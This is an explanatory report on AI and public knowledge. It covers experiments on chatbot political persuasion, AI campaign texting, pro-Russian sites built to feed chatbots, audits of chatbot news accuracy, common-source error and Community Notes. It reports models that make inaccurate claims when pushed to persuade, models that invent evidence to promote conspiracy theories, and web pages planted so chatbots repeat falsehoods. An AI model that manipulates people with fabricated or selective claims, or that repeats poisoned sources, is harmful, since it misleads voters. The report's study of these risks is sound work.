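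A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy fell in the more persuasive settings. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 7 of them inaccurate, compared with fewer than 6 claims, about one of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

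Lying itself does not seem to make a model more persuasive. One model that was explicitly instructed to make things up told more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive either. Accuracy probably falls because a model pushed to supply more facts runs short of good ones. A campaign could therefore keep most of the persuasive effect while telling the truth, but a developer who trains a model only to persuade has no reason to check its accuracy.

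### Voters in three countries

In a companion study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The largest shifts were among people who had initially favoured the other candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation.

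Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the models moved voters who opposed the candidate the models argued for by about 10 points around the 2025 national elections. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because few people had thought much about psychedelics, while most Americans had settled views on Trump and Harris by 2024.

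In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information about some positions than others. If so, a voter who hears from both sides' chatbots would get worse information from one of them, without either campaign intending it.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

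*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They later had two days of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

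| Persuader | Shift compared with a non-political chat, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Limiting the AI to human speed and length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and removed its whole advantage. This is better evidence for the information explanation than the earlier correlations, but the limit also changed the length and pace of the messages, so it doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the AI more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large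 Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives another reason for caution, since an instruction to use information made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive in the paper's first experiment.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift of about 2 points that lasts for months after one 14-minute chat is still remarkable, but the immediate figures alone might suggest a much larger permanent change.

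Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. For example, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, so the models were largely mobilising supporters, which doesn't require changing anyone's beliefs.

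### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and stayed down for at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found none false. The result was important because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met psychological needs and that facts could not change them.

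Costello, Pelrine and colleagues have since replicated this result and tested the reverse in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant. People also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial.

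The truth had some advantages. Arguments against a theory produced very large changes of mind more often than arguments for it. They also made people much less willing to post in support of the theory, whereas arguments for it hardly affected what people would post. These were mock posts that nobody published. A later conversation that corrected the false claims left people more sceptical than when they started. However, the correction came immediately and told people the first model had misled them, which a real propagandist would not arrange.

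Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made the biggest difference. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points when told to promote them, but still lowered belief by 11 points when told to argue against them. Sometimes the model was told to promote a theory, began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Results for newer models varied widely when the instructions allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14. About 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, which is further evidence that persuasion does not depend on the number of false claims.

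Even honest AI debunking has limits. It reaches only people willing to discuss their beliefs with a chatbot, and those who trust AI less change their beliefs less. It also depends on the available evidence being right. A chatbot that relied on *The Lancet* in February 2020 might have talked people out of thinking that COVID-19 could have come from a laboratory accident, and this would have looked like a successful debunking.

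### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers often define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, such as by flattering them, causing panic or faking popular support. By that definition, the models in these experiments mostly persuaded people rather than manipulated them, because they offered reasons. But epistemic security depends on whether a process tends to produce true beliefs, and a process that looks like reasoned argument may not do that. A useful test is whether the method would have worked just as well for a false claim.

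Ordinary GPT-4o fails this test. Suppose 1,000 people are unsure about various false conspiracy theories, and half of them talk to a model that argues against the theory while the other half talk to one that argues for it. Given the measured effects, average belief would fall by only half a point, although nearly everyone would have had a stimulating conversation full of apparent evidence. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on which side ran more chatbots. Instructing the models to be accurate would give the truth an advantage, and average belief would fall by about 3 points.

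Users can't easily tell whether a model is being accurate. In the 2026 comparison with expert persuaders, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Talking to an AI about politics may be a fairly good way to form beliefs if the developer has confined the model to accurate claims, but not otherwise, and the two kinds of conversation look the same to the user. Since users cannot check 37 claims in 14 minutes, most of the responsibility for accuracy falls on developers and on whoever writes the model's instructions.

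Even when GPT-4o had to be accurate, it made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The tobacco industry used the same method of selective sharing. The models in these experiments were instructed to defend one position, whereas Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, that persuasion by the better argument requires reliable information about many positions.

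Human advocates fail the test too, and nobody concludes that they should be banned. A good barrister can make a strong case for a guilty client, but the court also hears the other side, and a barrister who knowingly misleads it can lose the right to practise. One-sided persuasion does most harm where nobody answers it and nobody is punished for falsehoods, and both can easily be true of a private chat.

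The test is also harder to apply to opinions about policy, since a view on the right level of tax is not true or false in the way that a claim about last year's tax revenue is. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing how people's views change after talking to an AI with how they changed in deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced briefings and discuss an issue before giving their opinion. This is a sensible way to detect a model that moves people in a different direction from the polls, but it would be worse at detecting one that moves them in the same direction for bad reasons. Partisans may well disagree about whether the briefings were balanced.

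### From paid conversations to election campaigns

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and nobody else was competing for their attention. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In ordinary life, a campaign has to get people to talk to the AI, and its effect then has to last through months of advertisements, news and arguments with relatives.

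Few people who receive AI campaign texts in America seem to have a long conversation with the AI. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a partner at a company that sells AI texting, who says that 5–10% of people reply and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 recipients have something like the conversations in the experiments. The true numbers may be lower, since these come from a seller.

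In the best-documented case, an AI assistant texted 1.1 million Wisconsin voters before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026 to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a Democrat-aligned group, Defend Our Courts, hired a company called Convos for the work. Taylor won easily, but the result doesn't show whether the texts worked. If the reply rates above applied, 5,500 to 22,000 people had a long exchange. If one in 20 of them changed their vote because of it, that would be 275 to 1,100 votes. That is too few to have affected the result in 2026, or even in the state's 2019 Supreme Court election, where the margin was about 6,000 votes, but it could decide a closer race. A proper test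 would withhold the texts from a random group of voters and compare turnout in the two groups.

AI texting spread further in the midterm elections that November. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters anyway. But in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain who imagined a campaign contacting them penalised it both for using AI and for trying to persuade them.

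How AI persuasion compares with ordinary campaigning depends on whether one counts the cost of reaching people. Chen and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised support by 20 points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted a minute at most, and a campaign can show a video to people who don't want to talk. In an earlier study, Chen, Kalla and others (2025) included the cost of reaching voters and estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for traditional methods, though they noted that traditional methods were much easier to scale up. Newer models have probably widened the gap in cost, but they haven't made voters more willing to answer unsolicited texts.

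Disclosure is the usual proposal for protecting voters. Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Disclosure is fair to voters, but existing studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Warning people about persuasion may be more effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. The protection can't be complete, since Lin's participants changed their minds despite knowing what the model was trying to do.

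### Voters who start the conversation

AI can reach people much more easily when they ask the questions. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10–15% of Americans said they used chatbots to learn about elections, far more than the share who reply at length to campaign texts. These users want information and have no particular reason to expect persuasion.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the midterms that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. States United's *AI and Elections* collected about 900 answers from Google's AI and ChatGPT and found that they were inconsistent about where they sent voters for information. Neither finding shows how many people voted differently or failed to vote because of a bad answer, but a mistake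 in a widely used chatbot can reach many people at once.

The alternative to using AI tools may be worse, though. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters will not spend hours in the county clerk's office, and that AI tools are becoming more accurate. Purpose-built tools also look promising. Stanford researchers built an AI voter guide on non-partisan data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and tested it with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, who rated it accurate and unbiased. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people are bad at judging what chatbots tell them. The guide's restricted source material is a better reason to trust it.

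Campaigns have noticed that voters are turning to chatbots for information. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, strategists now publish more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. A candidate who does this well could influence thousands of chatbot answers without texting any voters. A law that requires campaign bots to identify themselves would not apply, because the voter would be talking to an ordinary assistant.

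## Many people relying on a few AI systems

Some campaign strategists openly write web pages for chatbots to read, and a network of pro-Russian websites appears to do the same covertly. The sites use the name Pravda, the Russian word for truth. They have very few readers, but an AI assistant that draws on them could pass their claims to millions of people who have never heard of the sites.

### Websites that hardly anyone reads

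*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* is a report by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. Sadeghi and Blachez explain that its operators only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

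One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, found that the sites have poor formatting, unreliable scrolling and no search function. It suggested that the operators may have built them to feed large language models (LLMs), a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The low readership doesn't prove this, because a contractor paid by the article might also produce millions of pages that few people read.

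Evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with Wikipedia-style sites, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites for Armenia went online before a hosting company blocked them. This clearly shows that some Russian propagandists are trying to influence chatbots, but not whether they succeed.

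A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training data or, much faster, from a web search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Although the title refers to training data, the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching, because companies do not retrain their models that quickly.

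Training data and search results need different defences. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network's sites from the model's training data, but this would not protect an assistant that later found the same sites through a search.

### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It worded each question in three ways and got 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the answers, debunked it in 48% and said nothing useful in 18%.

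A third of the prompts (150) were written as if by a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, so the overall rate is a poor estimate of how often chatbots misinform people who just want to know something. Not all of the 151 bad answers came from these prompts. Six of the ten chatbots also accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (Donald Trump's social network was never available in Ukraine). NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim and merely urged caution.

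A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Manchester and Bern, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

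The citations appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics with little reliable information available. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of topics, and that the Pravda sites copy everything instead of targeting topics with little coverage.

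Their data support the first half of this explanation better than the second. Data voids clearly matter, but a propagandist trying to influence chatbots would have most success on topics nobody else had written about, and publishing 10,000 articles a day will fill many of those gaps even if nobody targets them. Data voids may therefore be why grooming works, when it does.

The audits from 2026 fit this reading. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters working with NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. They left out the malign prompts, and the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, which analyses online disinformation, chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In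 that audit, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

An AI system can repeat a claim without endorsing it. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral once simply answered yes, but its answers varied widely when GDI repeated the question. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%.

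Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) describes how Demos tested five models on claims from another sanctioned Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Of the 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's aim and 30.9% used its claims without warning about the source. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), 52% refuted the claims. *Haversack of RAG*, a flyingpenguin blog post, objects that Demos asked leading questions about invented stories. Demos also found that 98% of the operation's pages let AI crawlers copy their text, but this is weak evidence that the operation planned it, because websites allow crawlers by default.

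| Test | What the questions were like | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malign | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Some on well-known claims, most on obscure ones | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | Neutral and leading | 180 | About a quarter failed to debunk it fully |
| Demos, 2026 | About one operation's claims | 3,000 | 17% served the operation's aim |
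| GDI, October 2026 | Chosen from known data voids | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |

These figures cannot show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because the questions, models and scoring all changed. They also don't show how often ordinary users get such answers. If 5 in every 1,000 questions about news fell into a data void and chatbots repeated a false claim in 70% of those cases, users would see three or four such answers per 1,000 questions. Outside researchers don't know the true share of questions that fall into data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues ask AI companies to publish aggregated data on what people ask.

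Assistants also weaken some defences, such as the European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets.

### Errors in ordinary news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI answers about news it examined. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025.

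Poor sourcing, such as citing a page that didn't support the claim, was the most common fault and affected 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio programme as evidence. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three combined.

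The 20% is more relevant than the 45% to whether people end up with false beliefs, since a correct answer with a bad link is still correct. The graders worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. They had also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which most users would not do. The study had no comparison group, such as people who looked up the same questions with a search engine.

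A repeat of the test at the BBC alone found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% within months. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, which was based on answers that were by then a year old. In a more recent test, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

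### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of those surveyed said AI was their main source of news. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* notes that use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

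The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. A third of people who used chatbots for news had asked one whether a news source was reliable, which gives chatbots influence over how people judge other sources.

The survey counted standalone chatbots but not the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. People may read these summaries without having chosen to use AI. In NPR's test, the summaries left false claims unchallenged more often than chatbots did. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to do so on most of the questions for which they appeared.

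### The jury theorem and common-source error

Common-source error is a mistake that many people make together because they rely on the same source. Even a fairly accurate AI assistant can cause it on a larger scale than any other source would. A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 helps to show when this kind of error matters.

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, their mistakes mostly cancel out. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, and a larger group would do better.

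Now suppose that each person copies a shared source with probability 0.1 and otherwise judges alone. The source is also right 60% of the time, so copying doesn't make anyone less accurate. But the majority is right only about 91% of the time. If the probability of copying is 0.5, that figure falls to 60%, so the group of 101 does no better than one person.

When the source is wrong, everyone who copies it is also wrong. If people copy with probability *c*, the chance that any one of them is right is then (1 − *c*) × 0.6. The majority of a large group can be right in these cases only if this chance is more than one half, which requires *c* to be less than 1/6. Below this tipping point, a large enough group will almost always be right, even when the source is wrong. Above it, the group is right only when the source is, and adding more people will not help.

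A better source changes the result.

| Probability of copying | Majority right if the source is right 60% of the time | Majority right if the source is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 95% |

If half the people in a group copy a source that is right 95% of the time, the group is right about 95% of the time. This is far better than 60%, but slightly worse than 101 independent people would do. If only a few people copy a good source, the group does better than if everyone were independent, because the copiers help when the source is right and the others can usually outvote them when it is wrong.

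By this measure, standalone chatbots are not yet a dominant common source of news. Even if all the weekly users copied everything from a single chatbot, they would be 10% of the public, below the tipping point of one in six. But the calculation assumes that everyone else judges independently, and people have relied on the same newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies for generations. Many of those sources have surely passed the tipping point on some questions.

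An average accuracy of 95% can also be misleading, because an assistant might be almost always right about well-covered events and usually wrong about an obscure Ukrainian village. An adversary can choose which questions to target, so the group may do worst on the questions the adversary wants it to get wrong.

Having several assistants helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose half of a large group copies an assistant's answer, and the copiers divide evenly among three assistants that are each right 95% of the time. If the assistants err independently, the majority of the group will be right about 99% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two assistants are wrong at once.

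In practice, different AI systems' errors overlap. Alyukov and colleagues found that several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same prompts. In 2025, the computer scientist Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and their assistants search the same web, so consulting three companies' assistants may provide much less than three independent opinions.

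### Similar ideas and weaker skills

AI could also make people's judgements less independent by making their ideas more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, which gave each writer a good reason to accept the help, but these stories were also more similar to each other. In a study of Indian and American participants, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI writing suggestions made the Indian participants' writing style more like the Americans'.

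By contrast, an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found that AI can make people's ideas more varied. More than 800 people from over 40 countries suggested unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants and, in some cases, from AI. When many of the examples came from AI, people's ideas became more varied as a group, though individually no more creative. The results may differ because Doshi and Hauser's writers were developing an AI suggestion, while Ashkinaze's participants were trying to think of something new. Neither experiment measured beliefs about facts, so both are indirect evidence about public debate.

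Reliance on AI could also make people worse at judging for themselves. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorising it. Offloading is often sensible, but people may lose a skill they stop practising.

The best experimental evidence comes from Turkey, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that they all took without it. Other students used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI, which suggests that the loss depended largely on how the tool worked.

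Experienced professionals may lose skills too. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics began using it to spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed. Patients may still be better off overall when AI is available, but these doctors would be less able to notice when it was wrong.

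In the jury example, the tipping point falls when people become less skilled. If people judging alone are right 55% of the time instead of 60%, a wrong source prevails in a large group once more than one person in 11 copies it, instead of one in six. A society that relies more on AI could therefore become less able to correct AI's mistakes, even if the AI has not got worse.

### When AI learns from AI

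Future models will learn partly from text that earlier models generated. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported an extreme case in which they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. They called this degradation model collapse. Rare information disappears first, because each model slightly underrepresents it and leaves less of it for the next model to learn from.

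But developers do not normally throw away their old data. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed that models did not collapse if researchers added the AI text to the original data instead of replacing that data. Sudden collapse is therefore unlikely in practice. A gradual loss of obscure knowledge is more plausible, and it would do the most harm on topics where reliable sources are already scarce.

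False claims can also circulate without retraining. A chatbot repeats an error it found on the web, someone publishes its answer, and another chatbot treats that page as confirmation. The invented disease bixonimania seems to have passed between preprints, chatbots and a journal in a similar way. The DFRLab's *The Pravda network* describes links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in corrections on X, which could make the same claims appear to have several independent sources.

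### Designing a better common source

Marchal and colleagues at Google propose that people should trust AI agents only if they show competence, behave in "epistemically virtuous" ways and make claims that others can test and refute. They also call for technical systems that record where information came from, and for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. The Polish study suggests a practical way to protect doctors' skills, which is to have them do some examinations without AI.

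Blocking known propaganda sites is a simpler measure, but it may achieve little. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Yet Claude agreed with the false claims about as often either way (10 and 13 times out of 34). The sample is small, but Sadeghi and Blachez had predicted this difficulty, because the Pravda sites copy claims that are also available elsewhere.

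It would probably help more if assistants said clearly when they had found little evidence. In the broadcasters' study, assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier test, so they try to answer almost every question, including those they cannot answer well. A warning also has to come early. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Claude's answer about Volnoye was better because it identified Russian state media as the only source of the claim.

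Developers could also regularly publish their error rates for each language and country, as the EBU asks. An audit only in English would have missed the result of a study in *Nature*, described by NPR, in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. This is probably because the government controls so much of the Chinese-language press.

The case for good assistants is strongest when they are compared with what people would otherwise use. NPR put the same questions to search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Search engines failed this way more often than chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood at all. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a chatbot had found him the only existing refutation, in Turkish, of one conspiracy theory. If their developers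 hold them to accurate claims, assistants can also talk people out of false beliefs, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed.

But an assistant can find a refutation only if someone has written one. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and colleagues found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. Reporters and researchers who fill data voids therefore improve every assistant's answers, but they may get little in return. The Reuters Institute found that only 4% of people say they often or always click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines, though the gap is largely because fewer people use chatbots for news. The EBU notes that the *Financial Times* has reported a 25% to 30% fall in readers arriving from search. If assistants take readers away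 from the publications they depend on without paying for the reporting, they will find fewer reliable articles and propagandists will have more gaps to fill.

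## Community Notes: letting users decide which corrections appear

Users of X also write corrections to one another's posts, called Community Notes. By October 2026, they had written 3.1 million notes and rated them 235 million times, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). X displays a note beneath a post once enough contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. The post stays up, and contributors' ratings determine whether a correction appears, whereas Facebook's managers chose which claims about the origin of COVID-19 to remove.

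### From writing a note to displaying it

Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. New contributors start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once their ratings have matched the notes' final outcomes often enough. A note explains what is misleading about a post and usually links to a source. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and the public can't see it until it passes this rating process.

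At first, a note passed if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Any group that turned up in force could win such a vote. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model with which Twitter replaced it. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

*predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)*

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The general average reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater term reflects how generous each rater is. The positions lie on an axis of disagreement that the software calculates from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. People who like the same notes get similar positions. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

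The note term is the part of a note's rated helpfulness that neither raters' generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. A note needs a term of at least 0.40 to appear. Wojcik and colleagues set this figure, and X's documentation has kept it as the basic threshold. The software finds the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. This penalty is five times greater for the note term than for the positions, so the note term is high only when viewpoint can't account for the note's ratings.

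Suppose raters fall into two camps, at positions −1 and +1. They are all equally generous, and the general average is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the first camp | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the second camp | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Overall share | 90% | 80% |
| Note's position | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result | Hidden | Displayed |

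Note A would have passed the old 84% rule and note B would have failed it. But note A's average rating is 1 in one camp and 0 in the other. The midpoint is 0.5, only 0.2 above the general average of 0.3, and the model attributes the difference between the camps to viewpoint. Note B's average rating is 0.8 in both camps, 0.5 above the general average.

Another thousand ratings from people who like note A would not help it pass, because the two camps' averages would stay the same. It could pass only if at least 40% of the second camp came to like it. A flood of one-sided input, like the one that overwhelmed the FCC's consultation, therefore has very little effect here.

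X has since added more models and checks. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), one of them requires a note's position to be less than 0.5 from the centre. Note A would fail that requirement too.

### Effects on belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users potentially misleading posts, some with notes and some without. People who saw a note that the model had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. However, the notes had no significant effect on whether people judged the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept a correction but still feel that the post speaks to a larger truth. In a separate randomised test during normal use of Twitter, people who could see notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or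 retweet those posts.

Twitter's staff ran those tests, but outside researchers have also found large effects. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, collected 237,677 posts on which contributors had written notes. They matched posts whose notes X displayed with similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, and compared how reposting changed once a note appeared. Displaying a note cut later reposts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

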